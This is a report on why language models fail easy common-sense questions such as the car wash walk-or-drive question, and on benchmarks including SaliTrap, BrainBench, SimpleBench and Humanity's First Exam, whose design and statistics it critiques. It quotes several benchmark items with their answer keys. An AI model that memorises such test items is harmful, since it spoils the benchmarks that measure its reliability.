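The template did much worse inside InterviewMate's full prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. Jo thinks the full prompt hurt the results because its instructions to lead with specifics and keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words made the model give its conclusion before going through the four steps. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through STAR, noted that the car has to be there and ended by recommending driving.

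That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. "Lead with specifics, not generalities" is an instruction to be concrete, and isn't clearly an instruction to put the conclusion first. The long prompt also gives the model the role of a candidate in a job interview, which makes a question about a car wash rather strange. Jo could have tested the explanation by removing only the "specifics" line, or by keeping the whole prompt and asking for the conclusion last.

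The follow-up also withdraws part of the first study. Jo now writes that its results don't support the design of InterviewMate's prompt, and that the original "drive" answer couldn't be reproduced. These corrections go against Jo's commercial interest, which makes them easier to believe.

Neither study includes a question where walking is right, such as the one about the gift card, so STAR may have made the model favour driving in general. Li and colleagues tested a similar instruction on both versions of their 100 pairs, telling models to break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. It raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04 and did not clearly help GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-OSS-120B. But models were told to give their choice on the first line of the reply. If that format stayed in place, a model without thinking mode had to choose before it could follow the instruction,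 which is the problem Jo describes.

### Whether the question leaves too much out

The question doesn't include the car's location. The car could already be at the car wash, in which case the owner would only need to walk there. A reader might also wonder why anyone would ask, since a person who knows the car has to be there has nothing to decide. On this view, recommending walking is a reasonable guess about an odd question.

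The question offers driving as an option, so the car is most likely at home. If it were already at the car wash, the person would need a second car to drive there.

The models' explanations also rarely mention that the car might be somewhere else. Jo sorted the wrong answers from Sonnet 4.5 and found that about 70% discussed only the distance and about 20% added reasons such as saving fuel. The remaining 10% acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One of these told the user to drive the car through the wash bay on arrival. Jo treats this as a contradiction, but the advice would make sense if the car were already there. So would Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion, in Opper's test, to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it. Ambiguity about the car's location might excuse a few answers like these, but it doesn't explain the ones about fuel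 and exercise.

One of Jo's prompts is a more direct test because it places the user at home and her Honda Civic in the driveway. With those facts but without STAR, Sonnet 4.5 still recommended walking 14 times out of 20. The six correct answers suggest that knowing the car's location helps a little, though some may have occurred because the prompt mentioned the car several times, which made it more prominent.

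Telling a model what the goal requires helps more than telling it where things are. In one version of their 100 questions, Li and colleagues added a clause saying, for example, that the couch is too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference. The models could use the requirement once it was stated, so their mistakes came from failing to supply it themselves.

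Another possible defence is that a good assistant should ask what the user means. Hay told IBM that such questions would get annoying very quickly. Opper's test didn't allow them, because the model had to choose one of two words.

### Impossible tasks with many numbers

Wu, Xue and colleagues, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance, proposed a more general explanation in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026). Under this explanation, which they call salience bias, details that stand out, especially numbers, lead a model to start calculating or planning before it checks whether the task is possible. They use the car wash only as an opening example, and their evidence comes from SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 other questions.

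In one of these questions, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand 120 metres in an open funnel, up to 8 kilograms at a time. The question gives the funnel's size, the worker's walking speed and the price of each trip, and asks for the number of trips and their total cost. Dividing 300 by 8 and rounding up gives 38 trips, but the sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel. In other questions, someone plans to raise their mark on an exam they have already taken by starting to study the day after tomorrow, or to pay at a supermarket with amusement park tokens.

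In the car wash question, a model only has to pick the option that works, which is driving. The tasks in SaliTrap can't be done as described, so the model has to object. This makes them more like the unsolvable problems in RoR-Bench, which models in 2025 almost never recognized without help.

Wu and colleagues gave the questions to 12 models. Another model sorted the replies by whether they objected and refused the task, did it without objecting, or pointed out the problem but did it anyway. The table shows some of the results. The rows don't add up to 100%, mainly because some replies pointed out the problem only after working through the numbers.

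| Model | Objected and stopped | No objection | Noticed but went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 51.8% | 33.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 59.0% | 23.8% |

The researchers acknowledge that the low scores don't show how often models fail this way in ordinary use. They rewrote the questions to fool a model and kept the ones that fooled it. They had used four of the 12 models in the final test, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, as the models to fool. Opus 4.7, which got the highest score, had also helped write the questions and judge the answers while the researchers were building the set.

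The paper doesn't report how people do on these questions. Many would probably start dividing 300 by 8 too, especially if the question looked like a school exercise. Going ahead after noticing the problem also isn't always a serious failure, because a reply that warned about the funnel and then worked out the 38 trips would at least have told the user what was wrong.

Within each of the four kinds of question in the set, the models more often got questions wrong if they had more numbers. This fits the idea that numbers distract the models, but the questions may also differ in length or difficulty. A better test would be to remove the numbers from a question and compare the answers. The distance experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to that, because they changed only one number.

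Wu and colleagues also argue that the models know the relevant facts but fail to use them. They took replies in which four models had noticed the problem but gone ahead anyway, and asked the same models directly whether the impossible step was feasible. Each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had chosen replies in which the model had already shown that it knew. They didn't repeat the test on replies in which the model raised no objection, which were the largest group of failures for most models.

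Jo's first study offers some support for the same idea in the car wash case. After Sonnet 4.5 had recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. Without STAR or the facts about the car, the model corrected itself in at least 95% of cases. The follow-up question almost states the answer, but the corrections show that the model could use the fact when given a hint.

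A short instruction to check whether the task is possible raised GLM-5.1's score on SaliTrap from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. Asking for a step-by-step check helped less. These results can't show whether the instruction also made the models object to possible tasks, because every task in the set is impossible. Li and colleagues found that a different instruction, which asked the model to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable, carried a similar risk. It increased how often DeepSeek R1 followed constraints that no longer applied by 31 percentage points, and it didn't help with constraints that still applied.

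### Answers from later models

By the time IBM published its article, Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, thought the question no longer worked as a test. She told IBM that it had been on Reddit and the models had learned it. More recent answers suggest that this is only partly true.

Since April 2026, Opper has run a website on which several models answer the same question and sometimes debate it. In one session, seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all chose "drive". In another, *I want to wash my car*, three of four models recommended walking, including Opus 4.8. In a third, Opus 4.8 recommended driving and GPT-5.5 recommended walking. Both models were among their developers' newest in the spring or summer of 2026, and both gave different answers on different occasions.

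Small changes to the question may also change the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended walking in Opper's session, where the car wash was 50 metres away, and driving in a session on Opper's site, where it was 100 metres away. That would fit the distance curves, but these are single answers, and the model's answer may vary at either distance.

These sessions show that models still made the mistake after it was publicized, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because visitors choose the question and the models, and each model usually answers once. All the models came out before September 2026, so the sessions don't show how later ones answer. A fair test of newer models would ask each one many times, with thinking on and off, and include new questions of the same kind, since models may now get the original right because of the publicity. In one session on Opper's site, a model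 justified "drive" by citing published results of the car wash test and naming models that had passed it.

In another session, the question didn't mention wanting to wash a car. One of the models in Opper's record called walking the more sensible default, since the person might be going there for some other reason. Claude Opus 4.6 told the person to take the car, because washing it was the whole point of going. That was a reasonable guess, but the question hadn't stated a purpose.

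## Everyday physical situations

Three years before the car wash question became famous for the wrong answers models gave, a model's correct answer to another question about everyday objects attracted attention. Researchers at Microsoft asked an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way. In March 2023 they published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 155-page paper that presented the answer as a sign of progress towards a machine that can do anything the human brain can.

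GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows, with space between them, and putting the laptop on top as a flat base for the next layer, according to *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a New York Times article republished by Khaleej Times. Probably no website had explained how to stack these objects, so the model likely had to combine facts about them, such as that eggs break easily and that several eggs can share a weight, rather than repeat a stock answer.

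One good answer can't show how often the model would succeed, or whether it would still succeed with different objects, such as six eggs and a teapot. Ece Kamar, a Microsoft researcher, told the newspaper that the model's behaviour wasn't always consistent. Outsiders couldn't check by asking again, because the public version differed from the one Microsoft had used, which OpenAI hadn't yet tuned to avoid unwanted content. A plan can also sound stable when it isn't. Eggs roll on a flat book cover, so someone would have to build the stack with real eggs to know whether it stands.

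In *A test of artificial intelligence*, a Nature article on the debate about machine intelligence, the complexity researcher Melanie Mitchell called for careful, systematic testing. For physical common sense, such a test also needs questions that leave the relevant physical fact unstated. The car wash question does this because it never mentions that the car has to be there, whereas the stacking question specifies that the stack should be stable.

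### BrainBench's hundred questions

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 short questions collected in March 2026, with five in each of 20 categories. Each category has its own trap. In one question, a user has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. In another, a user has lost their internet connection and asks whether to google the problem or call the provider. Other categories cover exponential growth, sarcasm and double negatives.

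Tang tested eight models, counting a model with thinking mode on as a separate model. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 80.3% with thinking mode and 77.3% without. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 70% and 77%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, scored 39.7%. A hundred questions are enough to show that the GPT-4o models did worse than the rest, but hardly enough to rank the newer models.

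The models got the question with no other instructions, and another model graded the replies. Tang writes that each model answered every question ten times, which would make 1,000 answers per model, but the results table lists 300, or three per question. The category scores for individual models also fit three attempts, since they are all multiples of one-fifteenth (five questions, three attempts each).

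The difference affects what Tang calls consistency, the share of questions a model gets right on every attempt. Opus 4.6 in thinking mode scored 74% and would probably have scored lower over ten attempts.

Six of the categories are about physical situations:

| Category | The trap | Average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit physical constraint | Walking because the place is near, when an object has to go too | 40.0% | 73% |
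| Wrong vantage point | Trying to see something from where it isn't visible | 40.0% | 67% |
| Broken device | Using the device that is broken | 60.8% | 80% |
| Wrong test conditions | Testing something at once, when the conditions make the result invalid | 63.3% | 93% |
| Self-defeating action | Doing the direct thing, which physically undermines the goal | 72.5% | 80% |
| Naive physics error | Repeating a popular misconception about physics | 73.3% | 93% |

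The first five averaged 55%, compared with 70% for the other 15 categories in the set.

### Why the rental car category averaged 40%

According to Tang, the models learned from a huge number of ordinary cases that walking is usually the sensible way to get somewhere close, and the question in the first row adds an unstated constraint that makes walking the wrong choice. The distance curves that Li and colleagues measured for the car wash question support this explanation.

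The 40% average depends partly on which models Tang included. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini got none of these questions right on any attempt. The other six models, all newer, averaged 53%, still well below their 76% average on the whole benchmark.

Tang describes 40% as near chance. In the published examples the user offers two options, so a model picking at random would be right about half the time. Both GPT-4o models got all 15 attempts wrong, which suggests a consistent bias toward the wrong option.

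Some of the errors may also be due to flawed questions. In one, the user needs to get a boat repaired at a dock 100 metres along the shore and asks whether to walk or sail. The answer key says "sail", because the boat has to be at the dock. But a boat that needs repairs may not be safe to sail, and a cautious owner might well walk over first and ask about a tow. Another of Tang's categories tests whether models recommend a broken device for a job it can't do, so a model that had learned not to do this could be marked wrong here.

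The question about the internet connection has a similar weakness. According to the answer key, googling needs the connection that is down, but many people would search using their phone's mobile data.

The results for Opus 4.6 are another reason to check the questions. The model got 11 of 15 attempts right in this category but was right every time on Li and colleagues' 16 questions in which something had to be at the destination. Li and colleagues had checked their questions on people, but Tang had not, and acknowledges this as a limitation. On three of the 100 questions, all eight models were wrong on every attempt. Those three should be checked on people first, because a wrong answer key would produce the same result.

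People seem unlikely to score 100% on this category, since many chose to walk in Opper's poll on the car wash question. Tang, however, writes that every human immediately sees that the rental car has to be driven.

### Whether the models had the knowledge

Tang also claims that the models know a car has to be present to be washed or repaired and just fail to use that knowledge. BrainBench can't show this because it has no separate questions about that fact. For each question about walking or driving, a proper test would include a second one about the relevant fact, such as whether a rental car has to be at the agency to be returned, and compare each model's answers to the two.

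The claim is probably still right for this category. In the studies by Jo and by Li and colleagues, models did much better after a hint about the goal, and a model that can explain car rental contracts has presumably learned that the customer has to return the car.

If a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, thinking mode should help, because it lets the model write down what the errand requires. With thinking on, GPT-5.4 got two more of its 15 attempts right, but Opus 4.6 got one fewer. These differences are too small to show whether thinking helps.

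The claim fits other categories less well. Questions about vantage points require a model to work out what is visible from a particular place, and it could know every relevant fact and still get the geometry wrong. In the naive physics category, Tang describes models as reproducing misconceptions from their training data, which would mean they have the wrong knowledge. Tang still concludes that the failures in general don't come from a lack of knowledge about the world.

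GPT-5.4 scored 27 percentage points lower on the physics questions with thinking on. Tang suggests that the model started with correct answers and then reasoned its way to wrong ones. That may be true, but 27 points is four attempts out of 15, and changed answers on just two of the five questions could account for it.

### The same questions in Chinese

Tang translated all 100 questions into Chinese and retested the eight models to see whether the English wording had caused the failures. The average score fell slightly, from 66.6% to 64.0%. GPT-5.4 in thinking mode dropped by 8.3 points and GPT-4o mini by 7.3, while Opus 4.6 without thinking rose by 6 points to 83.3%, the highest score in either language.

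The similar averages in English and Chinese make it unlikely that a quirk of English causes most of the errors. They don't confirm Tang's conclusion that the errors are failures of reasoning, because a debatable question, such as the one about the boat that needs repairs, is still debatable in Chinese.

### SimpleBench and the ice cubes in the frying pan

SimpleBench is an older set of multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, and his colleague Hemang published their report on it in October 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI describes the test in its *SimpleBench*. The test has 213 questions with six options each, and each model answers every question five times. The score is the average over the five runs, which estimates pass@1.

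Many of the questions look like arithmetic problems. The SimpleBench team has released ten questions, which James David Clarke reposted as *Simple Bench Public*. In the first, Beth puts four whole ice cubes in a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She puts in an average of five per minute while the pan is frying a crispy egg. How many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute? The options are 30, 0, 20, 10, 11 and 5.

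The decisive fact is the egg. A pan that is frying an egg is hot, so the ice melts and the answer is 0.

The numbers are all distractors, but they are consistent enough to make the question look like an arithmetic problem. An average of five cubes per minute over four minutes makes 20. Beth put in nine during the first two minutes and none in the fourth, so she put in 11 at the start of the third. Someone who does this arithmetic correctly finds both 11 and 20 among the options and has no reason to suspect a mistake.

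The answer is zero because the question asks for whole cubes, a word that is easy to miss, and a cube that has spent a minute in a hot pan is no longer whole. Some ice would probably be left. A 30-gram cube takes about 10 kilojoules to melt, so 11 of them take about 110, and a powerful 2-kilowatt hob puts out only 120 in a minute, some of which never reaches the ice.

The prompt gives the models some help by telling them that they always pick the most realistic answer and by asking those without reasoning training to think step by step. In BrainBench, the models got only the question.

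### SimpleBench scores since 2024

The best of the 13 models that the team tested at launch was o1-preview, with 41.7%. The best scores since then have roughly doubled:

| Date | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

The first two scores come from the leaderboard on SimpleBench's website in late 2025, and the third comes from a later version of the site, which listed Claude Fable as the top model. The last score is less certain. It comes from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a web page where a browser company reports a copy of the leaderboard from September 8 and labels the figures unverified. Tabbit lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. It gives Fable 5 the same 81.9% as the official site, which is some reason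 to trust the other figures.

Newer models didn't always score higher. On the late-2025 leaderboard, GPT-5.1 scored 53.2% and the older GPT-5 scored 56.7%, both at their high reasoning setting.

The best models now seem to have passed the human score of 83.7%, but that score comes from only nine people. The SimpleBench team said it lacked the money to recruit enough volunteers for a reliable average. According to Tabbit, each person answered 25 questions, which makes 225 answers, or about one per question. Even if those answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way, and differences between the nine people would widen it. The official site still described people as ahead of Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%, but that 1.8-point gap amounts to about four of the 213 questions. Both that gap and Fable 5.1's 2.9-point lead over people are within the margin of error.

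The *Simple Bench* team had also expected people to do better. Philip wrote on an early version of the site that English speakers, including bright high-school students, could score over 90%. Wunderlich had similarly overestimated how well people would do in Opper's poll. People who write trick questions know where the trick is, and they seem to underestimate how often others will miss it. This is another reason to doubt that BrainBench's questions are as easy as Tang assumes.

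### How the choice of questions affects the scores

Both benchmarks use only text, so they don't cover errors in reading images, but their makers chose and handled the questions differently.

Tang based BrainBench's 20 categories on known failures, drawn from earlier benchmarks (including SimpleBench), Opper's car wash test, online lists of AI mistakes and Tang's own experiments with models. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that a model gets a quarter of everyday questions wrong. But Tang doesn't seem to have removed individual questions that models could answer. All eight models got ten of the questions right every time, and the category on exponential growth averaged 95%.

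The SimpleBench team wrote its questions by hand and, according to Epoch AI, meant them to be hard for the models of the time. Random guessing among the six options would give 16.7%. In early results, GPT-4o scored 17.8% and GPT-4o mini 10.7%, so the wrong options must have misled the models.

Writing questions to make current models fail lowers those models' scores and exaggerates later progress. Some of a model's mistakes are quirks that the next model doesn't share, so the next model would score higher even if it were no better at reasoning about ordinary situations. This could explain some of the rise in scores since 2024, though it seems unlikely to account for a doubling.

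Tang has made the BrainBench questions public. This doesn't affect the March 2026 scores, but developers may train later models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Nezhurina and colleagues showed that a model can quickly learn a published question without learning a slightly different one. SimpleBench keeps all but ten sample questions private, so its later scores are less likely to be affected by such training. The protection is incomplete because the team has to send the questions to developers' services whenever it tests a commercial model, and the ten samples show developers what kind of question to train models on.

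Keeping test questions private makes flaws in the answer key harder to find, and those flaws matter more as scores rise. Anyone can read Tang's boat question and decide that its official answer is debatable. Philip has written that people with doctorates in several fields vetted the SimpleBench questions, but outsiders can't check them. If Fable 5.1 really scores 86.6%, it misses the equivalent of about 29 questions. Some of those may be plain mistakes about hot pans, and on others the model's answer may be more defensible than the official one.

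## Easy questions asked repeatedly: Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models 544 easy questions several times each, and checked whether a model could get a question and three variants of it right on every attempt. This test can distinguish a model that misses the same fifth of the questions on every attempt from one that misses each question about once in five attempts. SimpleBench averages five attempts at each question, so both models would score 80% on it.

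*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) counts 316 prompts with an image and 228 with text only. One image prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order; the answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them; the answer is four.

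### How Google DeepMind chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues started by collecting widely shared posts from X and Reddit, like the screenshots that made the river puzzles famous, in which newly released models had made elementary mistakes. The mistakes fell into five areas: logic, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. The researchers then put together 500 trial questions from social media, public lists of failures and elementary-level exams. Many of these questions needed several skills at once, so the researchers divided the five areas into 23 narrower skills and wrote new questions for each.

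The researchers call each new question a seed. A seed had to test a single skill, be easy to explain, be solvable without expert knowledge, and have "shock value", meaning that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd.

Finally, at least one model on a panel of five had to get the seed wrong at least once in four attempts. The panel, used in May and June 2026, consisted of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

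This rule is less strict than it sounds, because a question qualifies if any of the five models gets it wrong even once in four attempts. If every model on the panel answers a question correctly 97% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. This helps explain how the best models can score well above 90% on questions that the researchers selected because models had failed them.

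The researchers ended up with 321 seeds that met all the conditions. The finished benchmark has 136 families of four prompts and covers 20 of the 23 skills. Each family has a seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site. Nezhurina and colleagues similarly changed the numbers in the Alice question.

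### What pass@k and pass^k measure

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. If a model gets a question right with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The two models both score 80% on pass@1 but differ on pass@4 and pass^4. The model that always misses the same fifth of the questions scores 80% on both, because extra attempts never change its answers. The model that misses each question once in five attempts on average scores 1 − 0.2^4, or 99.8%, on pass@4, but only 0.8^4, or 41%, on pass^4. Opper's ten runs of the car wash question measured this kind of consistency for a single question.

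Kelly and colleagues apply both measures to whole families of four prompts. For family pass^4, a model has to get all 16 answers right, four for each prompt. Faisal describes family pass@4 as solving a family at least once, which presumably means getting each prompt right at least once in four attempts.

The researchers call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap. A small gap doesn't always mean that a model performs well, since a model that misses the same questions every time has no gap.

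### How one wrong answer can cost two-thirds of a family

The models answered each prompt six times, Faisal reports, although the family scores are about four attempts. The usual way to estimate pass^4 from six attempts is to consider every possible group of four and count the share of groups in which all four answers are correct. With c correct answers out of n attempts, the estimate is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

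Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are 15 ways to choose four attempts from six. If five of the six are correct, only five of those 15 choices contain only correct attempts, so the estimate is 5/15, or 1/3.

If Kelly and colleagues use this estimator and multiply the results for the four prompts, a family with 23 correct answers out of 24 scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%, although its pass@1 is 95.8%. A second wrong answer on a different prompt would lower the family's score to 1/9, or 11%, and three wrong answers on the same prompt would lower it to zero.

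The estimate for a single prompt is very rough. A model that answers a prompt correctly five times in six on average has a 48% chance of getting it right four times in a row, but six attempts can only produce an estimate of 100%, 33%, 7% or 0%. These errors average out over many prompts.

The published scores fit an estimator of this kind. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's top model, got every answer right in 92.4% of families. But 92.4% of the 136 families is about 125.7, so Astra must have received partial credit on some of them. A simple count of perfect families would have given 91.9% (125 families) or 92.6% (126 families).

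### The best models fail occasionally, in a few places

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4, they averaged 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% for Astra. Faisal reports 80.5% for Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, and 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The weakest model scored 18.6%.

Family pass@4 hardly separates the models. Among the 12 that Kelly and colleagues highlight, it ranges only from 98.5% to 100%, while family pass^4 ranges from 18.6% to 92.4%. So even the weaker models can usually answer these questions, but they don't do it every time.

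Lucky guesses can't explain much of this. If a counting question has five plausible answers, someone guessing at random has a 59% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. The chance of doing that on all four prompts in a family is about 12%.

On Humanity's First Exam, asking a question again often helps, although a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt to trust. Asking again wouldn't have helped with many of the recall errors in earlier studies. On RoR-Bench, for example, o1 got most of the altered problems wrong on every attempt.

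Astra's errors are concentrated in a small number of question families, so a user would find it almost perfectly dependable on most of these tasks and rather undependable on a few. It got 97.8% of single attempts right. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every question, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978^16), but its actual score was 92.4%. It lost the equivalent of about ten families out of 136.

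This affects Rojas's warning that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, can fail most multi-step tasks even when the model is 96% to 98% accurate, because small error rates add up. At 97% per step, the chance of getting every step right falls below half at 23 steps. But that calculation assumes that every step is equally risky and that the agent never notices a mistake. An agent could do much better on a long task made up of steps the model does well, and worse on a short one that repeatedly requires it to judge directions in a picture. The exam can't settle this because it tests only single questions.

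With 136 families, the scores are also uncertain by several points. According to Rojas, Kelly and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by recalculating the score on 10,000 random draws of families from the set. They drew whole families because a model that fails one prompt is more likely to fail its variants. A rough calculation for a score of 92.4% gives a margin of up to 4.5 points either way. Astra's lead of nearly 19 points over Fable 5.2 is too large to be luck, but models with similar scores could easily change order on a different set of questions.

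### Most wrong answers came from misreading pictures

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. In Rojas's breakdown, mistakes about position, direction or path make up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects make up another 23%.

Visual errors make up 73% of the wrong answers. A text-only prompt can't cause a visual error, so prompts with pictures, which are 58% of the total, produced at least 73% of the wrong answers. They therefore went wrong at least about twice as often as the others. If the 73% covers all 18 models together, it mainly describes the weaker ones, because they made most of the mistakes.

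Kelly and colleagues found that letting the models reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. One plausible reason is that written reasoning is good for checking steps the model can write down, such as spelling out a word and counting to its third letter. If the model has mistaken a blue letter for a green one, or seen two overlapping mugs as one, it may reason carefully from a wrong description. In principle, it could also use the extra time to look at the picture again, but the small gain suggests that current models don't do this very effectively.

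Faisal reports that the models also worked without web search or code. A model that could run code to enlarge part of a picture might do better on small details, so these scores may not apply to products that offer such tools.

The examples also show how hard it is to test one skill at a time. Kelly and colleagues classify the neon sign question as colour identification, but a model has to read the words, find the third letter in each, recognize its colour, keep the order and separate the answers with semicolons. A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. The mug question tests counting, but it also requires noticing faint steam and deciding which mugs are at the front.

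### Few of the questions test common sense

Only four of the 136 families test what Kelly and colleagues call commonsense and physical reasoning, such as gravity and the fact that hidden objects still exist. Two others test cause and effect or hypothetical situations. A model could fail all four commonsense families, get everything else right and score 97.1%, well above Astra's score.

The overall score is therefore poor evidence of how models do on questions like the car wash one. A separate score for common sense wouldn't help much either, because the result on a single family would change it by 25 percentage points.

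Another 13 families test whether a model can follow a strict instruction that goes against what it would normally write. These are somewhat closer to altered puzzles, where the usual answer is also wrong. But an explicit prohibition is harder to miss than one changed word in a familiar riddle, so a model might do well on these families and still make recall errors.

The exam also can't show whether a model understands what a user wants when the request leaves something out. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, and some of the users quoted in the post like the model. Still, a model could have this weakness and do very well on short questions that state exactly what to count or list.

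### People got about nine in ten right

At least three of four people answered each seed in the final set correctly, according to Faisal, and they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The five best models scored higher, at 96% to 98%, but their scores also include the variants.

The human average probably overstates how well people do on such questions, because the set contains no seeds that two or more of the four people got wrong. The selection also worked against the models, since at least one of the five on the panel had to get each seed wrong. Despite both biases, the best models beat people on single attempts.

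The average also shows that many of the seeds weren't trivial. If four people answered each of the 136 seeds, 90.8% means that 494 of the 544 answers were correct. At most one of the four could be wrong on any seed, so the 50 wrong answers were on 50 different seeds, more than a third of the set. A model's error on one of those seeds is less surprising than an error on a seed that all four people got right.

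The 90.8% can't be compared with the family scores, because it covers only one attempt at one prompt. Someone with that accuracy on four independent prompts would get all four right only 68% of the time, even with a single attempt at each. People's errors probably cluster too, so the real figure could be higher. A fair comparison would have the same people answer whole families several times, far enough apart that they couldn't remember their answers.

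### Selecting for failure exaggerates progress

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the benchmark over the previous six months. As with SimpleBench, scores would have risen somewhat even if the models had not improved, because a seed could qualify on a single unlucky mistake.

New attempts by the panel models would show how large this effect is. The failure rule applied to the seeds, so if those models did about as well on the seeds as on the variants, bad luck during selection would have had little influence. If they did better on the variants, some of the seeds' apparent difficulty might come from the particular wording or picture that had made a model fail.

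The failure rule also means that Astra's error rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower than the 2.2% it has here.

Google is also running a competition on Kaggle, its data science site, until December 15 to keep the benchmark up to date. People submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If Google adds those questions, scores on the new version won't be comparable with the present ones, so a drop wouldn't mean that the models had become worse.

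### Google as both examiner and competitor

Google sells some of the models it ranks here, but the ranking doesn't obviously favour them. Faisal puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on pass@1 with 97.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol second with 97.3%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 96.8%.

The selection panel may have helped OpenAI. It included two Gemini models and two Claude models but only one GPT model, so seeds had more chances to be selected because a Gemini or Claude model got them wrong. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same developer, the set would contain more questions that are hard for Gemini and Claude. Comparing scores on seeds that only one developer's models had failed would show whether this affected the ranking.

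A more serious concern is that Google is the only one of the competing developers with direct access to all the questions. It has published 112 of the prompts, or 28 families, and keeps the other 432 private so that developers can't train models on them. There is no evidence that Google has trained a model on the private questions, but outsiders can't rule it out. As with SimpleBench, they also can't check most of the questions for flaws. The articles by Rojas and Faisal came out within four days of the launch and mainly repeat Google's findings, so they don't provide an independent check. An outside organisation could address both problems by holding the private questions and running the tests itself.

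## How pretraining and preference tuning favour the familiar answer

Most of the errors described so far come from finished chat models. These have been through pretraining, preference tuning and often reasoning training, so an error doesn't show which stage caused it. Pretraining is the obvious candidate because the stock answer appears so often in the training text, and there is fairly good evidence that it contributes. Preference tuning could make the problem worse if raters like familiar answers, but this is mostly a plausible theory.

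### Probable text and correct answers

On the web, the text after the surgeon riddle is nearly always some version of "the surgeon is his mother". A base model learns to predict that answer. Fascendini and colleagues showed that finished models retain the text of many riddles.

Altered riddles are rare in pretraining text, and some of them are probably careless copies. Suppose 100 web pages contain a riddle with one word changed. On 60 of them, the writer miscopied the riddle and then gave the stock answer. On the other 40, the writer changed the word on purpose and gave the answer that fits. A perfect text predictor would give the stock answer a probability of 0.6, even though that answer is wrong. A model could therefore make recall errors by doing exactly what pretraining rewards.

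McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested a more general version of this idea on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They predicted that the models would do better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. One task was to decode a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% of the messages right when they were probable sentences and 13% when they were improbable strings of words. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it wasn't. It also once counted 29 letters as 30, a number much more common in ordinary text.

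*Embers of Autoregression* predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same difficulty. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. With 7/5 and 31, which have no special use, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. Ciphers that move each letter 13 places are over 100 times as common on the web as ciphers that move it 12. Given a 12-place cipher of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 produced a sentence about not being ready for the apocalypse.

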